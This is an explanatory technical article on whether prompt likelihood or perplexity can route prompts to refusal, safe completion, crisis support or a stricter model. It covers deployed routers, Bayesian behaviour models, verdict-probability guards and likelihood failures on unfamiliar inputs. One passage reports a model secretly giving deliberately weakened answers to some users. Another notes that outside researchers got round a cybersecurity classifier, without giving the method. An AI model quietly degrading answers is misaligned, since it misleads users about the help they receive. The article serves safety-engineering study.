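# Can Likelihood-Based Routing Reliably Detect Which Safety Behaviour a Prompt Needs?

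## What a safety router decides and what likelihood measures

A safety router is the component of an AI system that selects how to handle each prompt, either before or during the system's response. Most prompts get an ordinary answer. A few need a refusal, a question back to the user, support for a person in crisis, or a handover to a stricter model. These are safety behaviours, and the mechanism that carries one out (a filter, a special instruction, or the stricter model itself) is a safeguard.

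A safety router could base its decision on the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt, which engineers usually report as perplexity. Computing it takes little processing, and machine-learning researchers have long used related scores to flag inputs unlike a model's training data. No published study appears to test prompt likelihood as a way to choose among several safety behaviours, so the evidence has to come from related work on unfamiliar inputs, on perplexity filters meant to detect machine-generated attack strings, and on routers that use other signals.

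### The behaviours and what they depend on

Each prompt below could plausibly call for the behaviour beside it.

| Safety behaviour | Example prompt | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" | Answers in full |
| Safe completion | "How much energy does it take to ignite a firework display?" | Gives general and safety information, leaves out operational detail |
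| Refusal | "Write a program that locks a hospital's files and demands payment" | Declines, briefly and clearly |
| Clarifying question | "Fix the part of this script that keeps getting blocked" | Asks about the purpose before going further |
| Crisis support | "I don't see the point of being here any more" | Acknowledges the distress, stays in the conversation, points to human help |
| Handover to a stricter model | "Find the memory bug in this server and show that it is exploitable" | Sends the request to a model with tighter limits or weaker dangerous capabilities |

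Prompts on the same topic can belong to different rows. One of the test instructions in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tells a model to refuse clearly harmful requests, to go ahead if the user only wants harmful content classified, summarised or translated, and to ask one clarifying question if the intent is unclear and matters for safety. The same harmful text could appear in all three kinds of prompt.

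Intent also matters, and a prompt's wording often leaves it unclear. The firework question comes from OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which notes that the asker could be planning a holiday display, doing a school project or building explosives. OpenAI responded by training models towards a middle course. According to the accompanying paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the training penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and rewards both direct and indirect help. The paper found GPT-5 safer than the earlier o3 model on such dual-use prompts, and also more helpful. Safe completion makes it somewhat less important to read intent correctly, because a bounded answer does limited damage if the reading was wrong. The model must still decide which behaviour to use, since OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave,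 has them follow instructions except in specific categories that require refusal or safe completion.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, treats the problem as one of policy. It suggests that the model imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the response that works best across all of them. If they ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, most are probably curious or cautious and the information is easy to find, so answering is probably fine. A request for detailed instructions for making such gases deserves more hesitation. The right response also depends on how bad the worst outcome would be. The model should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use them to do harm, but it can help with others even if most senders mean ill, because they could do little damage.

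The same request can call for different answers depending on who is asking and in what setting. One example in the constitution is a request for information about medication thresholds. If the operator (the business that has deployed the model) says it works with intensive-care teams, Claude should be more willing to answer. If the operator warns of emotionally vulnerable users, Claude should likely decline. In a coding assistant, it should probably hesitate and suggest better resources. In a general assistant, it should probably answer, perhaps with a word about safety. A router that scores only the user's message would give all four cases the same score.

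Earlier messages have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary in isolation but mean something else after signs of distress. After OpenAI trained its models to use that context, safe responses in its own tests of long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI designed these tests to be hard, so the figures are a poor guide to average traffic, but they suggest that much of the relevant information lay outside the latest message.

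A safety router has to decide what kind of care a prompt needs as well as how much. A single scale from safe to unsafe, with more caution towards the unsafe end, does not work for crisis support. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examined how eight models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, using three datasets and four prompting conditions. The researchers derived internal representations of refusal without any suicide-related data, yet these representations contributed to refusals of people who were seeking support. The researchers do not conclude that the models mistook the disclosures for harmful requests, but a system with a single "dangerous" flag still risks turning away people in crisis when it should keep talking to them.

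In *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, the router labels each request it admits with an intent. A handler that the operator can configure then turns that intent into handling instructions. For example, a self-harm intent activates an instruction that passes the router's finding to the responding model.

### Two routers in use

ChatGPT has had a safety router since September 2025. Before then, it already used a real-time router to choose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Testing had begun by 28 September, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The router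 chooses a model for each message, any switch is temporary, and ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks.

OpenAI soon changed where it sent some users' sensitive conversations. According to *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), those on the automatic setting or on a non-reasoning model now went to GPT-5 Instant for a quicker reply. The same document also describes routing by age, which gives a more protected version of ChatGPT to users whom the system identifies as under 18 or whose age it cannot estimate with confidence. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that many paying users complained about losing their chosen model whenever a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive.

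The second router guards against misuse of a very capable model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor). When a classifier fired, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reasoned that users would find a reply from Opus far better than a flat refusal. It tuned the classifiers conservatively, knowing they would also catch harmless requests, and reported that they fired in under 5% of sessions on average.

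Critics quickly complained that the safeguards triggered too often and that one of them was secret. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". The secret safeguard applied to a fourth category of request, frontier AI development, which Anthropic put at roughly 0.03% of traffic. Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without telling the user, whereas the cybersecurity and biology switches had been visible from the start. Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the frontier AI safeguard visible too.

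Anthropic later adjusted its classifiers in both directions. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it explains that it deliberately sets them to fire on some requests that are probably benign, a buffer it calls a safety margin. After researchers at Amazon found a way round the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms in routine coding. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related switches fell by about 85% after Anthropic staff rewrote the rules that define the classifier's scope, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained it.

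The arrangement now covers Fable 5.2, and its response depends on the type of request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for offensive cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, chemistry and frontier AI development, while attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked with no fallback. The checks cover everything the model takes in, including files, search results and memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

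Anthropic uses trained classifiers. OpenAI describes a system that detects signs of acute distress but does not name the signal it uses. The two products illustrate the decision a likelihood-based router would have to make, but they are not evidence for or against such a router, because neither company describes prompt likelihood as the basis of its own.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

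A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Scoring an existing text requires no generation. One runs the model over the text and looks up, at each position, the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next. The product of these numbers is the likelihood of the text:

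p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

(For continuous data, such as many representations of images, the likelihood is a probability density instead.)

The product shrinks towards zero as the text grows, so people usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives the log-likelihood. With base-2 logarithms and the sign reversed, the sum is measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 contributes one bit, and each further halving adds another. Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the number of bits per token, or equivalently the exponential of the average negative natural log-probability per token.

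A text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25 has surprisals (negative base-2 log probabilities) of 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. The total is 8 bits, which corresponds to a likelihood of 1/256, and the average is 2 bits per token. The perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as if the model faced four equally likely tokens at every step. If the third token is instead a rare drug name with probability 1/8192, its surprisal is 13 bits. The total rises to 18 bits, the average to 4.5, and the perplexity to about 22.6. One uncommon word raises the perplexity more than fivefold, regardless of why the word is there.

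The score also depends on the reference model, which is the model that supplies the probabilities. It can be different from the model that answers the prompt. For example, a small open model can score prompts for a large proprietary one. A model trained on a lot of source code will give a Python script a lower perplexity than one that wasn't. A prompt's likelihood also changes if the reference model first processes the operator's instructions or the previous ten messages. A perplexity is therefore hard to interpret unless the reference model and context are stated.

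### Unfamiliar inputs and how to measure a detector

Likelihood routing grew out of research on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. An input is OOD if it comes from a different distribution than the data used to train a model or fit a detector. For example, an X-ray is OOD for a classifier of household pets. The boundary is less obvious for prompts, because they can be compared with at least two distributions, the broad mix of text in the reference model's training data and the ordinary traffic of one service. A jailbreak that has circulated on the web for years may be familiar relative to the training data but very unusual in a bank's help window.

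An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags those above a threshold. Researchers commonly judge it by two numbers. One is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (an input the detector should flag) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positive prompts score 9 and 6, and three negative prompts score 7, 5 and 3, the positive prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

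FPR95 is closer to what an operator would notice. It is the share of negative cases that a detector flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95% of positive cases. Even a modest share can be a burden when positive cases are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or about 500 in every million, contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector with a hypothetical FPR95 of 10% would catch 475 of those 500 and also flag nearly 100,000 other messages. OpenAI compares this problem to screening for rare diseases, where an accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

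Both measures are defined for two classes. They can show how well a score separates prompts that need crisis support from all others, or unfamiliar prompts from familiar ones, but not how well a router chooses among six behaviours.

### The case for likelihood, and the two questions inside it

The intuition behind likelihood routing is reasonable. Developers train and test a model's safety behaviour on the prompts they have thought of. An unusual prompt is more likely to be of a kind nobody has tested, so it seems prudent to handle it more carefully, perhaps by passing it to a stricter model. Low likelihood seems like a natural sign that a prompt is unusual.

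Likelihood scores also have practical advantages. Computing one takes a single pass over the prompt, possibly through a small model. More importantly, it requires no labelled harmful examples. An operator can collect ordinary traffic, look at the spread of perplexities and set a threshold in the upper tail. By contrast, Anthropic's biology update took several weeks of rule-writing, expert consultation and retraining, and its cybersecurity classifier needed a new version after outsiders found a gap. A score that does not depend on a list of known harms might, in principle, catch a new kind of attack on the first day it appears, provided that the reference model assigns it a low likelihood.

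That proviso shows that the intuition combines two separate questions, whether a prompt is unusual and what handling it needs. A question in a minority dialect, a pasted error log or a query about an obscure mineral may be highly unusual yet need only a normal answer, while a plain request for ransomware needs a refusal even though each word is easy to predict.

Likelihood can also fail to distinguish prompts that need different safety behaviours. *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (2026) describes a system that sorts expressions of distress by risk. It treats "I feel down today" as low risk and allows a generated reply with a light check-in. It treats "I feel I may lose control" as moderate risk, blocks ordinary generation and recommends trusted or professional support. Both sentences are short, common English. There is no obvious reason to expect their perplexities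 to reflect the difference in risk, although this is an inference from the wording, not a measurement.

Bayes' rule puts the gap in formal terms:

p(behaviour | prompt) = p(prompt | behaviour) × p(behaviour) / p(prompt)

A router has to estimate the left-hand side, the probability that a given prompt needs a given behaviour. A general reference model estimates something close to p(prompt), the denominator on the right. For any one prompt, that denominator is the same for every behaviour, so it cannot be used to rank refusal above crisis support, or either of them above a normal answer. Likelihood alone can inform the choice only indirectly, to the extent that prompts needing one behaviour tend to be more predictable across all traffic than prompts needing another.

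## Three ways to turn likelihood into a routing decision

A router can use token probabilities in at least three ways. A perplexity threshold scores the prompt under one general model and treats a high score as a warning. Behaviour models are separate language models, one for each safety behaviour, that each score the prompt so the router can compare the results. A verdict probability is the probability that a model, after reading the prompt, assigns to the behaviour it names.

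| | Perplexity threshold | Behaviour models | Verdict probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Prompt, one reference model, a threshold t | Prompt, a language model and a prior for each behaviour k | Prompt, a model trained or instructed to name a behaviour |
| Formula | Stricter handling if perplexity > t | The k with the largest log p(prompt given k) + log prior(k) | The k with the largest p(verdict k given prompt), sometimes with a threshold |
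| Cost | One pass over the prompt | One pass per behaviour | One pass, plus any reasoning the model writes before its verdict |
| Output | Ordinary or stricter handling | A behaviour, with a probability for each | A behaviour, with a probability for each |

A pass is one run of a model over the text. A prior is the share of traffic that needs a given behaviour, estimated before looking at the prompt.

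### A threshold on perplexity

The operator uses ordinary traffic to set a cut-off, such as the perplexity that only 1% of prompts exceed. The router then sends any prompt above it to a stricter model or a filter.

This design has a limit that no choice of cut-off or reference model removes. If all mistakes are equally bad, a router makes the fewest by choosing the behaviour with the highest probability given the prompt. The joint probability of a prompt and the behaviour it needs splits into two factors:

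p(prompt, k) = p(prompt) × p(k | prompt)

For each prompt, the second factor can be any set of non-negative numbers that sum to one, without changing the first factor, p(prompt). So even knowing p(prompt) exactly for every possible prompt is not enough to determine which behaviour any of them needs. Perplexity has the same limitation, because it depends only on p(prompt) and the number of tokens.

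If a prompt from a person in crisis and a prompt asking for ransomware have the same length and likelihood, a rule based only on the likelihood score must route them the same way, so it misroutes at least one. Adding cut-offs doesn't help, because both prompts still fall in the same band. Likelihood also doesn't reflect changes in policy. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, it changed which prompts should go to the fallback model, but the likelihood of each prompt stayed the same.

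The proof leaves open that a perplexity threshold could work well on some traffic. It would be a good router if nearly all the prompts that needed stricter handling had high perplexity and few others did. But that would depend on the traffic, and the operator could confirm it only with labelled examples, which the method was supposed to avoid. Choosing among several behaviours would require a less likely pattern, with crisis messages in one band of perplexity, ransomware requests in another and ambiguous requests in a third. Perplexity is also only one number, while a full set of probabilities over six behaviours contains five independent numbers.

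### One language model per behaviour

Behaviour models avoid this limit by instead estimating p(prompt | k), the probability of the prompt among prompts that need behaviour k. By Bayes' rule, multiplying each of these likelihoods by the behaviour's prior and dividing by the sum of the products gives the probability of each behaviour given the prompt. To choose one, the router only needs to find the behaviour with the highest log p(prompt | k) + log prior(k). The ratio of two likelihoods measures how strongly the prompt favours one behaviour over the other.

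Suppose three models score a 40-token message: one trained on general prompts, one on messages from people in crisis, and one on requests for offensive cybersecurity help. The log-likelihoods below are in nats (natural-log units).

| Behaviour model | Total log-likelihood | Posterior, equal priors | Prior from traffic | Posterior, traffic priors | Posterior if per-token averages replace totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
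| General | −120 | 0.119 | 0.97 | 0.868 | 0.970 |
| Crisis | −118 | 0.880 | 0.02 | 0.132 | 0.021 |
| Cyber | −125 | 0.001 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.009 |

The message's log-likelihood is 2 nats higher under the crisis model than under the general model, which makes the message e², or about 7.4, times as likely under the crisis model. With equal priors, the posterior probability of a crisis (the probability after seeing the message) is 0.88. But general prompts are 48.5 times as common as crisis messages in this traffic, and using priors that reflect this lowers the posterior to about 0.13.

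The router would then give a normal answer, which may be the wrong decision because the rule treats all errors as equally bad. If leaving a person in crisis without support is more than about 6.6 times as bad as offering support to someone who doesn't need it, a probability of 0.13 is enough to justify crisis support.

The last column mistakenly uses the average log-likelihood per token instead of the total. This is an easy mistake to make because most software reports perplexity or average loss per token. Dividing by 40 gives averages of −3, −2.95 and −3.125, which shrinks the crisis model's lead from 2 nats to 0.05 and leaves the posteriors almost equal to the priors. In effect, the router has counted a 40-token message as a single token of evidence. To overturn these priors, the crisis model would need a lead of about 3.9 nats. With totals, a lead of 0.1 nats per token is enough within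 40 tokens. With averages, the lead would have to be 3.9 nats per token, so the crisis model would have to assign the average token about 48 times the probability that the general model does. Averaging also removes the effect of message length. For a message twice as long with the same average lead, the crisis posterior is about 0.53 using totals but still 0.021 using averages.

Dividing by length is defensible if something restores the scale. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) used language models conditioned on a desired and an undesired attribute to steer a larger model away from toxic text. It divided log-probabilities by length because this made generation more robust for texts of varying length, then multiplied the result by a scale learned in training. A scale of 40 would exactly restore the evidence in the example, but if the models were perfect, it would be too large for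 a 10-token prompt and too small for a 400-token one. Because real models are imperfect, there is a case for damping the totals. If two behaviour models differ in some irrelevant way, such as how much probability they assign to punctuation, that difference accumulates over a long prompt and can outweigh the relevant evidence.

### How DEMix sets its priors

The most developed version of this calculation is in *DEMIX Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model with eight sets of expert parameters, one for each source of training text: newswire, computer science papers, US court opinions, medical papers, web documents, news articles, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. In training, a document's source determines which expert processes it. At test time the source may be unknown, so the paper treats it as a hidden variable. Each expert assigns a probability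 to the text so far, and Bayes' rule converts these probabilities into a posterior over the eight sources. The posterior provides the weights for mixing the experts when the model predicts the next token.

The experiments compared three priors. A uniform prior gives each training domain a probability of one eighth. An updating prior is a moving average of the posteriors from earlier blocks of text, with older blocks counting for less. A cached prior is estimated from a sample of the target text (100 sequences, or 102,400 tokens) and then stays fixed. On eight domains absent from training, the smallest model had an average perplexity of 24.5 with the uniform prior, 21.9 with the updating prior and 21.4 with the cached prior. The largest model had 18.7, 17.1 and 17.0. An ordinary model of that size, with no experts, had 17.8, so at that size the experts helped only with the updating and cached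 priors.

Each prior has a plausible counterpart in a safety router, although nobody appears to have tested whether they transfer. A cached prior resembles an estimate from a sample of the operator's traffic. An updating prior could carry information from one message to the next within a conversation. If earlier signs of distress had raised the crisis prior from 0.02 to 0.20 and lowered the general prior to 0.79, the same 40-token message would have a crisis posterior of about 0.65. Carrying the prior from one user to the next would make no sense, because consecutive prompts on a busy service are mostly unrelated.

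A single prompt may contain too little text for a reliable estimate. Gururangan and colleagues found that their domain estimates were noisy at first and usually settled after about 50 blocks, or some 51,000 tokens. They were characterising whole collections of documents, so the figure is not a minimum for classifying one prompt. Still, a router must decide from perhaps 40 tokens, and prompts that need different safety behaviours may differ less in wording than court opinions and product reviews do.

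DEMix also shows what happens to text that fits none of the categories. Its posteriors always sum to one, so it has to assign even unfamiliar text to its existing experts. It assigned computer code from GitHub and commercial contracts mainly to the web-document expert, one of the most varied of the eight. This is sensible for predicting text, but in a router the broadest model would probably be the one for general prompts, and a new kind of dangerous request could be assigned to it with a confident posterior. Catching such a request would require a separate check on whether any of the models gives the prompt a high likelihood.

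A later method drops the likelihood comparison. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, grouped documents into clusters by their word frequencies and trained a separate language model on each cluster. To choose experts for a new text, the system turns the text into a vector, measures its distance to each cluster's centre and gives more weight to the experts for nearby clusters. This needs no extra passes through the experts and no sample of target text, and it does not assume that neighbouring documents come from the same source. Using only the two or four nearest experts worked about as well as using all of them. *IR3DE* (2026) similarly uses token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, to select a domain expert by a vote across tokens.

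Choosing by distance takes less compute, but it groups texts by vocabulary, and prompts on the same topic can need different behaviours. In both papers, Gururangan's teams also aimed to predict text better, and they measured success mainly by lower perplexity. When a text could belong to either of two domains, an expert mixture can blend their experts' predictions. A safety router usually has to choose one behaviour, so an error that would only slightly raise DEMix's perplexity could give a user the wrong response.

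### What the behaviour models must learn from

Behaviour models can separate prompts that a general model scores alike, but only if each is trained on representative text. The crisis model's training data should include explicit, indirect and euphemistic disclosures, in the languages and styles its users write in. The general model's data should cover everything else, including novels about suicide and questions from nurses. If the crisis examples came from support forums and the general examples from chat logs, the comparison would partly measure whether a prompt reads like a forum post.

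For some behaviours, it isn't clear what text would be representative. A prompt needs a clarifying question when something important is missing from it, and prompts like "Fix the part of this script that keeps getting blocked" have no characteristic vocabulary. Labelling is also difficult when the right behaviour depends on intent. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* sorts what models do into policies such as refusal and clarification. It classified only outputs, and excluded or merged any category that required a judgement about intent. A team collecting prompts for behaviour models could not avoid the problem that way.

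A router's builders would have to estimate the priors from a sample of real traffic. *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification* (2019) takes them from the frequency of each label in the training set, which works if labels are about as frequent there as in the text to be classified. That would not hold for a router, because its builders would deliberately gather far more crisis messages than their 2% share of real traffic.

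The models' likelihoods must also be comparable. A better-trained model can assign higher likelihood to almost any text, and the router would then favour its behaviour regardless of the prompt. *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) addressed a version of this problem in authorship identification, using one language model per candidate author. It divided each model's perplexity by that model's average perplexity on a common set of texts before comparing them. Training all the behaviour models from the same starting point, with the same tokeniser, would reduce the problem but might not remove it.

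This approach may have an advantage for rare behaviours, which will have few examples. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers on nine public text datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment, news topics and hate speech. One type computed the likelihood of the text under each label, and another, an encoder, predicted the label directly. Among 12-layer models, the likelihood classifiers did better with little training data, but their lead shrank as the data grew. Among single-layer models, only the encoder kept improving with more data. The encoder also tolerated damaged input better. The 12-layer encoder's score fell by 10% when 51% of tokens were randomly deleted, while deleting 38% was enough to cause the same drop for the left-to-right likelihood classifier. Kasa and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so the results may not carry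 over to behaviour models built on large pretrained ones.

### The probability of a verdict

The third design asks the model for a decision and reads the probability of the answer. For example, a guard model (one trained to judge whether text is safe) might assign a probability of 0.9 to the token "unsafe" and 0.1 to "safe". These numbers measure the model's confidence in its decision, not the probability of the prompt, so a ransomware request with very low perplexity can still have a refusal probability near one.

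*HiRoute* (2026) routes each prompt x using p_safe(x), the estimated probability that x is safe. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the model answers with no added safety prompt. Otherwise the system adds learned prompts matched to the estimated risks. The notation can be misread as the likelihood of x under a model of safe text, which is a different quantity.

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, apply this design to three behaviours. Their guard model reviews each action that an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a file, and decides whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. The model first writes some reasoning, then produces one of three decision tokens. If refusal has the highest probability, the system refuses. Otherwise it computes the probability of executing as a share of the two remaining options:

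q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

It executes the action if q reaches a threshold and otherwise asks the user. With probabilities of 0.5 for execute, 0.3 for ask and 0.2 for refuse, q is 0.625, so it asks at a threshold of 0.68 and executes at a threshold of 0.6. The operator can therefore move the boundary between acting and asking without retraining the model or weakening its refusals.

On 1,436 test cases, the guard chose correctly 91% of the time, against 73% for the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7. Chen and colleagues had trained their 4-billion-parameter guard on the same kind of data as the test cases and gave the larger models only instructions, so the gap mostly reflects task-specific training. On an email service absent from the training data, the lead narrowed to 85% against 81%. The experiment covers agents' actions, not users' prompts, and does not include crisis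 support. It does show that verdict probabilities can sort cases among more than two behaviours without the system computing the likelihood of its input.

Behaviour models and verdict probabilities are more alike than they seem. Kasa and colleagues trained one left-to-right model with the label before the text and another with the label after it. The label-first model scores the whole text once per label, while the label-last model reads the text once and predicts the label. The label-first model generally did better with little data and the label-last model with plenty, so a team with a few hundred crisis examples could reasonably choose differently from one with a few hundred thousand.

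### ScoutRoute mixes two signals

*ScoutRoute* (Bharucha and Pandhare, October 2026) is designed to send each question to whichever of five open language models will answer it correctly. A small "scout" model first reads the question, and a separate classifier based on word frequencies decides what kind of question it is. For mathematics and programming, the router uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the scout's internal activations to predict whether each of the five models will succeed. For common-sense and general-knowledge questions, it uses the scout's mean log-probability.

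| Routing method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Random choice | about 35% |
| Probes alone | 63.2% |
| Mean log-probability alone | 65.0% |
| ScoutRoute | 67.8% |
| Perfect choice every time | 82.7% |

Mean log-probability did slightly better than the probes, which is the most favourable result for a likelihood-type signal in any of these routing experiments. But the differences are small. The router accuracies that Bharucha and Pandhare report all match whole numbers of questions out of 323, which suggests a test set of that size. If so, ScoutRoute beat log-probability alone by nine questions.

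The log-probabilities were also much worse than the probes at estimating the chance of success. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, ranged from 0.36 to 0.47 for log-probability across five scouts, and from 0.13 to 0.24 for the probes. A router needs well-calibrated probabilities when its decisions depend on a small chance of serious harm.

ScoutRoute's published formula is also limited by its use of a single score. For common-sense and general-knowledge questions, it gives all five candidate models the same value, the scout's mean log-probability, and then selects the candidate with the highest value, so it cannot rank them. The working system must break the tie, but Bharucha and Pandhare do not explain how, which makes it hard to attribute the 65% to log-probability. The task also differs from safety routing, because ScoutRoute predicts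 which model will be correct, and a model can answer a dangerous question correctly.

### The closest direct test

No published test covers several safety behaviours, and the nearest experiment uses only two labels, safe and unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, a guard model that compares how likely a text is under each label. It uses a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. The system hides some of the prompt's tokens and measures how well the model restores them, first given the label "safe" and then given "unsafe". The score is the estimated log-likelihood under "unsafe" minus the one under "safe", so a positive score means unsafe. With equal priors, this is the behaviour-model rule for two behaviours.

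Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on 40,000 examples and compared it with 12 existing guards that predict a verdict. It had the highest average F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, across six test sets of prompts and responses. However, its score of 84.9 was barely above WildGuard's 84.8. Its probabilities were clearly more reliable, with an average calibration error of 0.088, compared with 0.109 for WildGuard and 0.138 for the largest Qwen3Guard, another strong classifier. LLaDA-Guard correctly passed 88% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito, while WildGuard passed 77%. Some guards passed over 93% of these prompts but missed more unsafe content.

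Lek and colleagues also isolated the effect of the scoring method by having the same trained model predict the verdict token directly. Comparing likelihoods instead raised F1 by 1.9, 1.7 and 0.2 points on the three prompt-only test sets. Even this modest gain probably overstates the likelihood method's advantage, because training had rewarded the model for restoring text under the right label, not for predicting verdicts. A model trained to predict verdicts from the start would have been a fairer comparison.

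LLaDA-Guard, too, relies on more than likelihood. Its training pushes the two scores apart when they favour the wrong label, much as an ordinary classifier's training would, and a second training term keeps the model good at restoring the text. It therefore needs thousands of labelled safe and unsafe examples, which a plain perplexity threshold does not. By default it also runs six scoring passes per decision, three for each label, where a verdict guard typically needs one. Going from two labels to six behaviours would triple that to 18 passes and require labelled text for each behaviour. Lek and colleagues tested only English text with binary labels, and they caution that the results do not guarantee robustness to other ways of classifying harm or to attackers who adapt to the guard.

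## Why models can find unfamiliar inputs more likely than familiar ones

A perplexity threshold works only if unfamiliar prompts tend to have low likelihood. That assumption can fail badly for image models, which sometimes give much higher likelihoods to a new kind of picture than to the kind in their training data. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some of their explanations apply to any probability model, including a language model, while others depend on features of images that text does not share.

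### The failure on images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image model called Glow on two collections of small pictures, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and FashionMNIST (clothing). They then compared its scores on new pictures from the same collection with its scores on a different kind of picture, either house numbers (SVHN) or handwritten digits (MNIST). They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is like bits per token but averaged over pixel values. A lower figure means a more likely image.

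| Glow trained on | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images | A single flat shade | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) | 0.589 | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) | 0.339 | 8.686 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of house-number scores was shifted towards higher likelihood, so the gap was not caused by a few odd pictures. Flat images had the highest likelihood of all. Random noise had a very low likelihood, so the score was still good at detecting inputs more complicated than the training data.

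Glow also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than familiar images after training on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection. The same happened with the variational autoencoder (VAE), which reconstructs images from a compressed code, and with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts tokens. The effect disappeared when the datasets were swapped. A Glow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods, and a Glow trained on digits gave clothing images lower likelihoods.

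Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the cause was the way Glow calculates likelihood. Glow is a normalising flow, a network that reversibly converts each image into a vector that should look like Gaussian noise. Its log-likelihood adds a noise term, the log-density of that vector, to a volume term, which measures how much the network stretches the space around the image. The noise term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term more than made up for it. So they trained a version whose volume term was the same for every image. House numbers still scored higher, which showed that differences in volume were not necessary for the effect. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. House numbers scored higher throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.

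Nalisnick and colleagues also offered a partial explanation based on variance. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. If the log-density curves downwards from a central peak, data clustered more tightly around the centre will have a higher average log-density. For the constant-volume model, a second-order approximation predicts this result whatever the network's weights. The researchers call the approximation crude, but in a simple test, moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and house-number images, as it predicted.

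### Likelihood mixes familiarity with simplicity

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the effect with a standard identity. Let q be the distribution that produces the test inputs and p the model that scores them. The average surprisal is

average of −log₂ p(x) = Σ q(x) log₂ [1 / p(x)]

Multiplying and dividing by q(x) inside the logarithm splits the sum in two:

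Σ q(x) log₂ [1 / q(x)] + Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the inputs, meaning how unpredictable they are even to a perfect model of their own source. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits needed because the model has learned a different distribution. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions match. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires the divergence, but likelihood provides only the sum of the two terms.

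Suppose a model perfectly fits its training source, which has an entropy of 3.5 bits per symbol. New data from that source then has an average negative log-likelihood of 3.5 bits per symbol. A simpler, unfamiliar source with an entropy of 0.5 bits and a divergence of 2 bits from the model averages only 2.5 bits, so the model assigns its data a higher likelihood than data from the training source. The unfamiliar data would score as less likely only if the divergence exceeded 3 bits.

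The effect does not occur when the sources are swapped. A perfect model of the simple source averages 0.5 bits on data from that source. Data from the complex source must average at least 3.5 bits under any model, because the divergence cannot be negative. The complex data therefore always scores as less familiar on average.

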